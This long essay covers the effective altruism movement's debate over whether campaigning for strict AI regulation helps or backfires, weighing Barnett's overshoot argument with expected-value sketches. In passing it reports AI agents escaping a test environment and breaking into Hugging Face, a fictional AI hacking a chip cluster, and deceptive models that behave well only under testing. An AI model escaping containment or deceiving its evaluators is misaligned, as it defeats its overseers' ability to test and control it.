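# Effective Altruism's Debate over AI Regulation: Does Advocacy for Strict Rules Help or Hurt?

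## Effective altruism, AI risk and the range of proposed rules

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and work can do the most good. Many of its members think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and since 2023 some of them have campaigned openly for laws that would slow or stop its development. Others share this fear but doubt that the campaign helps. Some expect governments to regulate AI heavily whether or not anyone campaigns for it, and think that campaigning would make the rules stricter than is best. Others expect loud demands for strict rules to turn politicians against mild ones too.

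### The movement and its money

Effective altruism took shape fifteen to twenty years ago. Yáñez-Richards traces it to Oxford academics such as William MacAskill and to the ideas of the philosopher Peter Singer in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). It has no leader or spokesperson; the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it, as Khaleej Times reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Its donors have paid for malaria vaccine trials, campaigns for farm animals, pandemic preparedness and, increasingly, work on AI.

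The movement uses a test to choose these disparate causes. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (2025), applies three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money others already give) and tractability (how much progress additional funding would bring). Lead poisoning scores well on all three. It causes around a million deaths a year, a toll comparable to that of malaria or tuberculosis, yet until recently it received only $10–15 million a year in philanthropy, less than 1 percent of what either of those diseases received. Lead exposure can also be reduced. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels there fell by roughly 30 percent.

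AI catastrophe ranks high on the first two criteria. The worst case would kill everyone alive, and longtermists, who see humanity's long future as a pressing moral priority, also count the loss of every later generation. Coefficient Giving argues that safety is neglected because competition leaves it underfunded. The rewards for a more capable system come at once and go to the company that builds it, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. The case is weaker on tractability. Much of the dispute over regulation is about whether anyone knows which laws would help and how to get them passed.

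In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, about 1,850 respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, from no resources at all to top priority. AI risks tied with global health for first place. About 70 percent put each at or near the top, and 35 percent gave AI the highest rating, against 30 percent for global health. People who described themselves as highly engaged in EA rated AI higher than the rest did. Respondents split into two camps over longtermism, and a reader objected that someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can justify the concern without appealing to unborn generations. That seems logically right, but people who endorsed longtermism did tend to rate AI higher.

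Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI grantmaking puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026.

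Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the press in November 2026 that global health has for many years received much more EA money than AI. That is probably true of past years, but it fits a little awkwardly with these figures. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, about a third of it to AI, and the 2026 forecast for AI alone would match that total. Its global health budget is also growing, so Robinson's comparison may still hold. The AI figures cover research, security and training people for the field. They are not a measure of advocacy, and Coefficient Giving does not say whether they include any policy grants.

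Other important donors include Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, reported in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it had directed over $50 million in 2025 and that its AI team had supported US policy advocacy. Sam Bankman-Fried, once among the movement's most visible donors, stopped donating when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. He is serving a 25-year prison sentence.

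The policy organisations range from research centres to protest groups. GovAI, a research centre, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, study AI governance and advise officials. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence, writes open letters and recommends legislation. Encode, which began as a youth group, and the Center for AI Policy took up lobbying, and PauseAI organises protests. It is hard to say where EA stops and a separate AI safety movement begins. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay for a meeting of EA organisers, describes AI safety as a field with its own momentum and institutions, whose student groups often displace EA groups on campus. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) Many people who campaign for strict rules would not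 call themselves effective altruists.

EA also has ties to the companies that such rules would bind. Yáñez-Richards reports that EA donors helped finance the founding of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a figure in EA's early days but now keeps his distance from it.

### From quiet advice to open campaigning

Before 2022, most EA money in this area went to technical research, and the policy work was discreet. Muehlhauser set out the reasoning in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* around 2021, when he was choosing AI governance grants for Open Philanthropy. His example of success was the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, and his account of it includes no public campaign. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on the security of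 the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill that Carter had helped to draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

Muehlhauser did not know what to put in the briefing about AI. He was concerned about "transformative AI", software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk from it or raise the risk by giving the lead to states with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, in addition to the ordinary doubt about whether anyone could reach it.

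Uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm can greatly raise the cost of each unit of expected benefit. Muehlhauser imagines a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If we extend his example so that half of the "nothing" cases instead do 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, and the cost per unit rises to $100,000. A funder with many other uses for its money will often decline such a grant. Open Philanthropy accordingly funded research (GovAI), training and advice to governments (CSET), and scholarships, but funded advocacy only when it felt fairly sure about it.

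Some people in the field thought the caution had gone too far. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that AI safety researchers were enthusiastic about making enormous efforts to solve huge technical problems, yet dismissed the idea of slowing AI almost without thought. She argued that anyone who fears that someone will build a machine that destroys the world should obviously consider trying to prevent its construction.

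Three months later the idea was on front pages. On 22 March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

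More than 31,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The Decoder named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two eminent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among them. The letter was therefore not narrowly an EA document, and it was milder than its reputation. A week later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market. The laboratories did not pause. But publicly asking governments to halt a technology was very different from briefing two senators, and the letter made this a request that respectable people could publicly endorse.

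The change reached the largest funder within a month. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled his earlier agnosticism and listed laws he now tentatively favoured, some of them very strong. He wrote in a personal capacity and disclosed that he sat, unpaid, on Anthropic's board. He wrote that the United States "generally over-regulates", but he made an exception for AI because half of the AI experts who responded to a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. He still thought any item on the list might do net harm. He cared less about slowing AI in 2023 than about creating the means to slow it later, in what he expected to be the most dangerous period.

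Open campaigning grew from there. Contributors to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held a formal debate on a pause in September 2023. In October the Future of Life Institute and Encode published a joint letter under the title "AI Licensing for a Better Future". The fight over California's bill SB 1047 followed in 2024. In July 2026, after OpenAI's experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and an amended version of a bill called the FRONTIER Act on the same day. Within a week 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that urged the government to slow the automation of AI research, and Encode had helped to organise it. (The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile account in a student newspaper, treats all this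 as a premeditated EA operation. The events are real enough; the inference leans heavily on who once worked for whom.)

By that autumn, some lawmakers were seeking out people who warned about AI. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays an anecdote from Nate Soares, who has spent years warning of extinction from AI and used to struggle to get politicians' attention. Soares went to Washington to meet one representative and ended up meeting about six, who kept coming in to ask how much time was left. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead AI policy work in Washington. According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, some technical safety jobs start at around $1 million a year with equity, while public campaigners earn much less and attract far more hatred.

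### The ladder of rules

"Regulating AI" can mean almost anything from requiring paperwork to imposing a ban. The main proposals appear below, from least to most strict. A "frontier" model is one of the most capable at a given time.

1. Reporting and transparency. A developer would have to tell a regulator, and sometimes the public, what its systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. Muehlhauser proposes compulsory incident reports on the model of aviation, many of which the regulator would keep confidential.

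2. Security standards. A developer would have to protect its models from theft, during training as well as afterwards. Muehlhauser's version for frontier models covers computer systems, buildings and staff.

3. Independent audits. A developer would have to let outsiders test its models and check its claims about safety. The Week's *AI* carries a proposal from Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan for mandatory audits by expert bodies under government oversight.

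4. Liability. A developer would have to pay for harm that its systems cause. Muehlhauser wants the law to settle this for clear physical and financial harms, including those that follow from careless security, and to deal in particular with models that take actions of their own.

5. Licensing with prior approval. A developer would have to obtain the government's permission before it trained or released a frontier model. A licence to develop such models is on Muehlhauser's list, and in May 2026 The Week relayed reports that the White House was considering a "formal government review process" before release.

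6. Computing limits. A developer would have to keep its training runs, or its stock of chips, below a ceiling. The pause letter quotes a suggestion from OpenAI itself that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast their computing power grows.

7. Conditional pause. A developer would have to stop work above some level of capability until the world had met stated conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, with some 134,000 signatures, is a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

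8. Indefinite worldwide halt. A developer in any country would have to stop large training runs, with no date for resuming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of extinction from AI, asked for this in *Time* magazine in March 2023, with no exemption for governments or armed forces.

The proposed rules depend on one another. Muehlhauser argues that security duties are hard to enforce unless the government knows, through licensing, who is building what. He also argues that control over computing power fails if anyone can assemble a large cluster of chips unobserved, so he would track the chips and license the clusters. A pause would also require tracking, because nobody can verify that training has stopped without knowing where the machines are. So people who disagree about the strictest rules may want many of the same milder ones.

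### Two meanings of "heavy"

People call a rule heavy either because complying with it takes a lot of staff, lawyers and time or because it can stop development, and they often argue past each other by mixing the two. A rule can have one property without the other. Extensive reporting and audit requirements could occupy whole departments at every AI company and never prevent a single training run. One of Muehlhauser's more modest ideas, a power cutoff for large data centres that works without a network connection, would be cheap compared with the data centre and would let somebody end a training run at once. The six-month pause was similar, since most companies that use AI would have had nothing to do, while a handful at the frontier would have had to stop.

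So one person who is thinking of decades of paperwork can say that governments always stifle new technology, while another who is thinking of the next giant training run says that they will never restrain AI. Both may be right, because they have different senses of "regulation" in mind. Muehlhauser thinks that his country regulates too much in general and that frontier AI calls for ambitious regulation, and these views are consistent for the same reason.

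When the concern is catastrophe, the main distinction between rules is whether they can stop advanced AI from being built or released. Heavy rules can stop or long delay it, and include licensing with prior approval, limits on computing power, and moratoriums. Targeted rules address a specific risk and let development continue, usually through reporting, security and audit duties. Liability is hard to classify, since the threat of ruinous damages might deter a company as effectively as a ban. Enforcement also matters, because if failing an audit bars release, the auditor is in effect issuing licences. The review that the White House was weighing in May 2026 could be either kind of rule, depending on whether officials would have had the power to refuse approval.

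### Three questions that run together

Someone who says that "pushing for strict AI rules is a mistake" may mean that the rules would be bad, that advocacy would not produce them, or that advocacy would do damage along the way. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Someone can also consistently want a worldwide pause, think that no campaign will ever win one, and worry about the campaign's effect on everything else on the agenda.

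A campaign can leave the world worse off in two ways, through policy harm or political backlash. Policy harm occurs when a government adopts a rule that makes the outcome worse. Muehlhauser's early fear was of this type, that strict laws in the United States and Europe would push AI development to places that take less care. Evidence about policy harm has to come from how rules work once they are in force. Political backlash occurs when advocacy makes good rules less likely to pass, for instance because opponents organise against the whole subject. Evidence about it has to come from how voters and politicians respond to demands.

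The value of a campaign for a rule is *d* × *V* + *S*, where *d* is the change the campaign makes to the probability that the rule passes, *V* is the value of the rule if it passes, and *S* is the total value of side effects, including effects on other rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing law would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that a campaign raises the law's chance of passing from 20 to 25 percent. Before side effects, the campaign is worth 0.05 × 2, or a tenth of a percentage point. Policy harm makes *V* negative, so if the law instead raised the chance of catastrophe by 2 points, the same campaign would lose a tenth of a point. Backlash against the law itself makes *d* negative, and a campaign that lowered the original law's chance of passing by 5 points would also lose a tenth of a point.

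The two objections do not reinforce each other, however. If licensing would be harmful and campaigning for it makes it less likely, *d* and *V* are both negative and their product is positive, because the campaign has helped to block a bad law. A critic who thinks that a pause would be dangerous and that demands for one provoke a backlash therefore has to argue that the harm comes through *S*, because the backlash also defeats milder and better rules.

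## The argument that more advocacy would overshoot

Matthew Barnett expects governments to regulate AI too heavily even if effective altruists never ask them to, and he concludes that anyone who adds to the pressure makes the excess worse. This worry is more general than most warnings about policy harm, which concern a particular bad law. He assumes that campaigns work but doubts *V*, the value of what they win.

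On 25 April 2024, Matthew Barnett used his EA Forum thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, to set out the argument that more advocacy would overshoot. His post lists five views that separate him from most effective altruists and make him less inclined to support heavy AI regulation. Barnett, who later co-founded an AI start-up, said he was mostly stating these views without defending them at length.

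### From a strong response to an excessive one

Barnett begins with an argument for advocacy, but he rejects its premise that society, left to itself, would regulate AI too little. He agrees that if the premise were true, campaigning for rules would do good by bringing policy closer to the optimal level.

He expects the default response to be strong even without help from effective altruists. He is forecasting where policy will end up, so the fact that governments had few AI laws in 2024 does not refute his view. Five months earlier, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) had predicted that rules would become stricter and broader as companies released more powerful systems and the public grew more afraid of losing control of them.

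A strong response can still fall short of what the danger calls for. Barnett relies on a base rate to argue that the response will be too strong. He thinks that societies have regulated most technologies too heavily, and he finds it difficult to name even one that is clearly underregulated today. He had made a similar point about temperament that February, when he suspected that most people are too cautious about new technology. Some effective altruists believe instead that most people want to rush ahead, and that a movement that leans towards safety corrects for this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the April post with a counterexample, synthetic biology and "gain-of-function" research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it). Barnett asked him why he thought those needed more regulation.

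Barnett adds that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to break the pattern, and people who fear extinction are most likely to disagree with him on this point. A base rate is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing special about the case, but they believe that AI, unlike most technologies, could do harm from which society would never recover. If they are right, the optimal level of regulation is far higher for AI than for most other technologies, and rules that would stifle an ordinary industry might still be too weak.

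Barnett's argument here depends heavily on his other four views. He expects alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) to be fairly easy, doubts that any single AI could seize power by surprise, thinks that AIs that do not share human goals would matter morally about as much as humans do, and hopes that AI will soon save many lives through better medicine. Each of these views lowers the optimal level of regulation. Someone who rejects all four can agree with everything he believes about governments and still think governments will do too little.

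He concludes that his own advocacy would probably push policy "even further in the direction of 'too much regulation'". This is a claim about marginal impact, and it can be true of one person without being true of the whole movement. Suppose that governments alone would regulate less than is optimal, but that existing advocates will push policy past the optimal level. The movement may then have done good on balance, even though another advocate would do harm.

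### Strictness as a single number

Suppose that outcomes improve as regulation gets stricter, up to some optimal level, and get worse beyond it. A little extra strictness then helps if the default level is below the optimum and hurts if it is above. Barnett thinks the default is probably above the optimum.

A campaign can push regulation past the optimal level and still do more good than harm. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so that *W*(*r*) = −(*r* − *r*\*)², where *r* is the strictness of the rules and *r*\* is the optimum. A campaign that adds *D* to the default strictness, *r*₀, then changes the outcome by *D* × (2(*r*\* − *r*₀) − *D*). If the default is 2 units too lax, a push of 2 reaches the optimum and gains 4. A push of 3 overshoots by one unit but still gains 3, and only a push of more than 4 leaves the world worse off than no campaign would.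 If the default is already too strict, any push for stricter rules does harm.

Nobody knows where *r*₀ and *r*\* are, so the argument has to work under uncertainty. Barnett calls overshoot likely, but an advocate also needs to consider the size of the two possible mistakes, since one may be much larger than the other.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the default is already too strict, in which case one more unit of strictness makes the outcome worse by 1, and a 20 percent chance that it is too lax, in which case the same unit makes the outcome better by 10. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so advocacy is worthwhile even though it is four times as likely to make things worse as to make them better. If the gain in the lax case is only 3, the expected gain is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and advocacy is not worthwhile.

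Extra strictness breaks even here when the gain is 4 times as large as the loss. In general, if *p* is the probability that the default is too strict, extra strictness has a positive expected value when the ratio of gain to loss exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). The ratio must exceed 9 if *p* is 90 percent, and 19 if *p* is 95 percent.

Barnett does not do this calculation, but another of his five views suggests roughly what ratio he would use. He considers AI's benefits for people now alive "commensurate with the downside potential of existential risks". (An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.) This suggests a ratio nearer to 1 than to 10, and at a ratio of 1 the example comes out at −0.6. So he and the advocates may disagree about governments less than it seems. A good part of the dispute is about how large the harms and benefits of a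 delay would be.

### Are the losses lopsided?

Advocates of strict rules usually think that the ratio is enormous because extinction, unlike excessive caution, is permanent. They had already given this reply to an earlier overshoot argument, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risk from AI. In November 2023 he told UnHerd that he had begun to worry about overreaction. He still wanted slightly more concern about AI than there was, but he thought that people tend to follow one another and that spreading fear might lead to what amounted to a permanent ban. He considered this unlikely, though less so than a year before.

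Zvi Mowshowitz collected the responses in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most associated with Yudkowsky's views, granted that society might overreact but thought underreaction "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". A reader argued that humanity would have a thousand years to correct too much caution, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake of building an AI that humanity cannot align.

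The reader's argument assumes that people could reverse an overshoot. If they couldn't, even Bensinger would count it as a disaster, since he reports that MIRI's leaders would regard never building AGI as the worst catastrophe in history. Bostrom fears that stigma could settle into an orthodoxy nobody can challenge. Something else, perhaps synthetic biology, might then destroy civilisation before it built AGI. Mowshowitz doubts that social attitudes last that long. Assuming that AGI is not too hard to build and that civilisation survives the next few decades, he puts the chance of stopping AGI indefinitely between 1 and 10 percent.

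Neither Bensinger nor Mowshowitz expects to hit the optimum. When people ask Bensinger to describe a realistic future in which humanity survives, he generally describes one in which society overreacts somewhat. Mowshowitz expects that in most of the futures where he is still alive and writing, he will be complaining that many AI rules went too far. They accept a probable overshoot to avoid something worse, as in the +1.2 case in the example above.

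Richard Ngo, an AI safety and governance researcher, objects to a different part of the reply. In a comment on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), which argues that governments are poor guardians against AI risk, Ngo discussed p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He wrote that people who put it at 10 percent had until recently been natural allies of people who put it above 80. But in his view, the rules that the more pessimistic group thinks sufficient have a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe themselves. They could lead to totalitarian control or leave AI to governments that are worse at alignment than companies would have been. He was not sure how high the chance was, but thought it plausibly high enough to break up the alliance.

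An example with invented numbers shows why more advocacy might overshoot. Suppose heavy rules would halve the risk of catastrophe from AI but add a 6 percent risk of their own. For someone with a p(doom) of 80 percent, the rules remove 40 percentage points of risk and add 6, a large net reduction. For someone at 10 percent, they remove 5 points and add 6, a slight net increase. These two people should therefore vote on opposite sides, even though both want above all to prevent a catastrophe.

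Ngo's point suggests that the irreversible losses are not all on one side. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the AI education group fast.ai, similarly warns that if AI turns out to be powerful enough to threaten everyone, rules meant to make model development safe could create an imbalance of power so extreme that it destroys society, and that the effects of those rules may be impossible to undo.

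This argument is weaker than it first looks, because both of the dangers Ngo describes also exist without heavy rules. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, wrote in the same discussion that AGI itself makes totalitarianism more likely, and that he supports a pause partly to gain time to deal with that. Only the risk that regulation adds to the existing one should count against it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, thinks some kinds of regulation would reduce that risk.

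Governments can also build dangerous AI whether or not they regulate companies. Tabarrok's example is nuclear technology. Governments strictly regulated its civilian use while racing each other to build weapons. David Mathers, commenting on the EA Forum copy of Tabarrok's essay, replied that a government could barely regulate AI companies and still spend vast sums on military AI. He added that because companies do much of the basic science, any rule that slowed them would also slow military AI.

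The worry about incompetent governments applies only to rules that move the work of alignment from companies to the state. Kokotajlo asked Ngo which serious proposals from the pessimists carried the dangers he described, and Ngo did not answer in that thread. One candidate is Kokotajlo's own most ambitious idea, confining all AGI research to a single United Nations project whose member countries would vote on each major training run. By contrast, it is hard to imagine that a duty to report what a model can do would bring about a tyranny, so for mild rules the balance of losses probably still favours regulating. For the heaviest rules, both regulating too much and regulating too little may lead to catastrophe, and in the earlier example, raising the harm from excess regulation from 1 to 2.5 is enough to cancel a gain of 10.

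Ngo also borrowed advice from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, that someone who thinks everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. Their best remaining hope is that their whole view of the world is wrong, and if it is, a desperate gamble might wreck a world that was going to be fine. Kokotajlo answered that the same principle would forbid surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. He conceded that regulation often goes badly but said that worlds without any are even worse.

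Garrabrant's advice holds if nothing can save the doomed worlds, because then only the others matter to the decision. If a rule would save some of the doomed worlds, they have to be counted too, especially by someone whose p(doom) is 80 percent. Still, the advice is a useful check on a view that another commenter, Seth Herd, reported among readers of the discussion. He wrote that many of them thought the situation so desperate that it made sense to gamble on almost any change. Herd did not share that view and asked for a closer analysis of what regulation would do.

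### Content as well as amount

The arguments so far assume that regulation is only a matter of more or less. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, objects to this assumption in a reply reproduced in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. He expects society to overreact and underreact at once, taking dramatic steps that help very little and neglecting simple ones that would help a lot.

In the notation above, *r* becomes a list of numbers, one for each rule, and each rule has its own best setting. Greenblatt's reply to Barnett gives an example. In April 2024, Greenblatt thought there was about a 3 percent chance that someone would build, within the year, an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, and that it would be extremely bad for the United States if a foreign power stole it. He argued that this risk alone justified rules requiring very high security, even if alignment were no problem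 at all. Someone could accept this argument, also think that AI companies face far too many restrictions on copyright and hiring, and conclude that AI law is too strict in some areas and too lax in others.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett urged effective altruists to worry less about whether regulation happens and more about whether it is "thoughtful and well-targeted". His cautionary example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 1998. Congress wanted to stop piracy but did not fully understand the technology it was regulating. The law made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for purposes that infringed nobody's copyright. Some critics argue that it also discouraged cryptography research around the world and left computer systems less secure.

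His premise about the default response even supports some kinds of advocacy. If governments are going to pass a major AI law whatever effective altruists do, campaigning for one achieves nothing, but a competent suggestion about what it should contain might achieve a good deal. A commenter called Mjreard made a similar argument against Tabarrok, using German energy policy as an example. Mjreard argued that Germany's investment in solar research in the early 2000s did enormous good for the climate, and that its advocates did not have to support the country's restrictions on nuclear power. Germany was going to have a flawed energy policy anyway, and the choice was whether it would include a bet on solar. Tabarrok replied that this was fair.

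Mowshowitz treats the ideal level of public concern as lower when the response is better. A government that can accurately target dangerous training runs does not need the public to be frightened enough to accept a crude ban. If he is right, campaigners who work out better rules also reduce the amount of public fear they need.

Kokotajlo, who wants far more regulation than Barnett does, makes nearly the same distinction. In an exchange with Tabarrok, he wrote that if he had a megaphone to shout "More regulation of AI!" to the whole world, he would not use it. He prefers to campaign for particular rules that he thinks would work. At a minimum, he wants companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. He also wants each company to publish the goals and constraints its AI is supposed to have and the evidence that it has them, which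 would let outsiders see if the evidence is weak.

But specific rules may be more vulnerable to industry influence than blunt ones. Kokotajlo has long worried about regulatory capture, in which companies steer their regulator for their own benefit. In 2024 he saw politicians settling on a mixture of safety tests and promised precautions, which he thought companies were very likely to capture. The result might be a pause for everyone except the large laboratories that most needed one. He considers some detailed proposals strictly better than a pause and easier to pass, but also more complicated and easier to corrupt. Simply demanding a pause appeals to him because it gives companies less to distort. Advocates who follow Barnett's advice and aim for precision may end up with a rule whose details the industry writes.

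Even so, Barnett and Kokotajlo disagree less than their general attitudes suggest. When Kokotajlo asked about a one-year pause, Barnett said he was open to it but not yet convinced that the benefits would justify the drawbacks. Neither defends pressure for regulation in general.

### What is left against a specific proposal

An advocate of a single well-designed rule can answer Barnett that it does not matter to their case whether AI law as a whole is too heavy, so long as this rule is missing and would help. The EA Forum commenter tlevin used much the same reasoning against Tabarrok, accusing him of confusing the claim that governments will probably regulate AI badly by default with the claim that campaigning for a specific rule does harm. Tabarrok had shown the first, but the second does not follow from it.

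Tabarrok answered that the arguments for one rule help to pass others. People who want a safety law usually have to make the public or Congress afraid of AI first, and frightened politicians can use that fear to pursue whatever they already wanted. He pointed to the May 2023 Senate hearing where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which he called his own biggest nightmare. Other senators asked about royalties for local newspapers and for the singer Garth Brooks.

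These spillovers belong in *S*, the side effects in the formula for a campaign's value. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a campaign raises the chance of a good security rule by 5 percentage points and the rule is worth 2. The direct gain is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Suppose the fear it stirs up also raises the chance of each of ten bad rules by 1 point, though no one in the campaign asked for them, and each rule would do harm of 1. The expected harm from each is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, too small to notice, but the total is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which cancels the direct gain.

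Tabarrok's evidence is a single hearing, which is not very strong. Senators who care about copyright would presumably have asked about royalties even if nobody had warned them about extinction. Advocates can also crowd out bad rules. Mjreard sees effective altruists in this field as an organised interest group with narrow aims that competes with more selfish lobbies for the same officials' attention. Mowshowitz thinks that ordinary politics will always drift towards the wrong worries about AI, and that the only remedy is to be loud about the right ones. He gives Bostrom himself as an example, arguing that without Bostrom's work there would be much less concern about extinction and only slightly less general unease about AI. If advocates can direct fear that precisely, *S* might even be positive. That probably depends on how a campaign argues. An advocate who explains how thieves could copy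 a model's files gives a senator less to reuse in support of other rules than one who says that AI will kill everybody.

Tabarrok also replies that advocates may win the rule they want, but others decide what it becomes after it passes. In the 1970s, American environmentalists won almost exactly the legal powers they asked for, including the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. He argues that the act now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels, because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. Many AI proposals would require permits for models, much as NEPA does for construction.

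The commenter tlevin answered with a list of American and international rules that he thinks worked, including the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, and the bans on leaded petrol and on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Tabarrok would have to show that NEPA is a better guide to AI policy than these rules, or that failures like it are more common. The bans have something in common with Kokotajlo's case for a pause, because interest groups have little room to reinterpret a ban on one substance, whereas a procedure can delay anything it applies to. But simplicity can't fully explain why the rules on the list worked, because the Clean Air Act is long and complicated.

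Barnett's original question also applies to any rule that officials can adjust. If training runs above some amount of computing power require a licence, officials have to choose the threshold and can lower it later, perhaps after a frightening accident, when the public is least likely to favour regulatory restraint. An advocate of the licence who thinks that officials tend towards excess should expect them to set the threshold too low, and should count that among the campaign's likely effects. They could ask for a fixed threshold, an expiry date for the licence requirement, or a test that exempts companies that pass it. The danger is smaller with Kokotajlo's reporting duty, because officials who tighten it can demand more paperwork but can't use it to stop a training run.

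## Would strict rules come without effective altruists?

Barnett's fear of overshoot depends on his forecast that governments will act forcefully on AI whether or not effective altruists ask them to. He had defended that forecast in November 2023, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, by arguing against the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", the belief that society will miss the dangers of AI until it is too late, or do little about them, unless people who already fear extinction step in.

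### Barnett's evidence and forecast

Stories about the future often assume that people won't react to a growing danger. In one that the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had published the year before, an AI model hacks a large cluster of chips and the public forgets the news as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had named this expectation "sleepwalk bias" in 2016, found the scene implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills and don't take one as a sign of many more to come. He expected a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year to frighten them much more.

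Barnett thought that 2023 had proved Schubert right. That year, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain hosted an international summit on the subject, and eminent AI scientists signed a statement that warned of "extinction". Congress held a hearing on AI risk, and the pause letter made headlines. Yet AI was still fairly harmless, and its economic effects were tiny. Because all this activity came just after the new language models appeared, Barnett concluded that the models had mainly caused it, rather than any special push from effective altruists.

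He expected the rules to keep tightening because people usually think ahead and listen to experts, AI would improve over years in ways everyone could see, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

He gave a 60 to 90 percent probability that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. A deceptive model behaves well during testing and pursues other aims the rest of the time. The tests he had in mind included running a model in a simulation, using a second model as a lie detector, and altering a model's internal numbers until it is "drunk" and then interrogating it.

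His advice to aim for well-targeted rules followed from this forecast. He said he was mainly criticising public advocacy, and he wanted effort to move to problems that governments would probably miss, such as the slow drift of AIs' values away from human ones. He was especially sceptical of a 2022 post that recommended slowing AI with "stupid regulations".

### The replies

A commenter answered that none of these policies "just happened". People, many of them from the AI safety community, had put a huge effort into them, and the commenter concluded that there should be more of this work.

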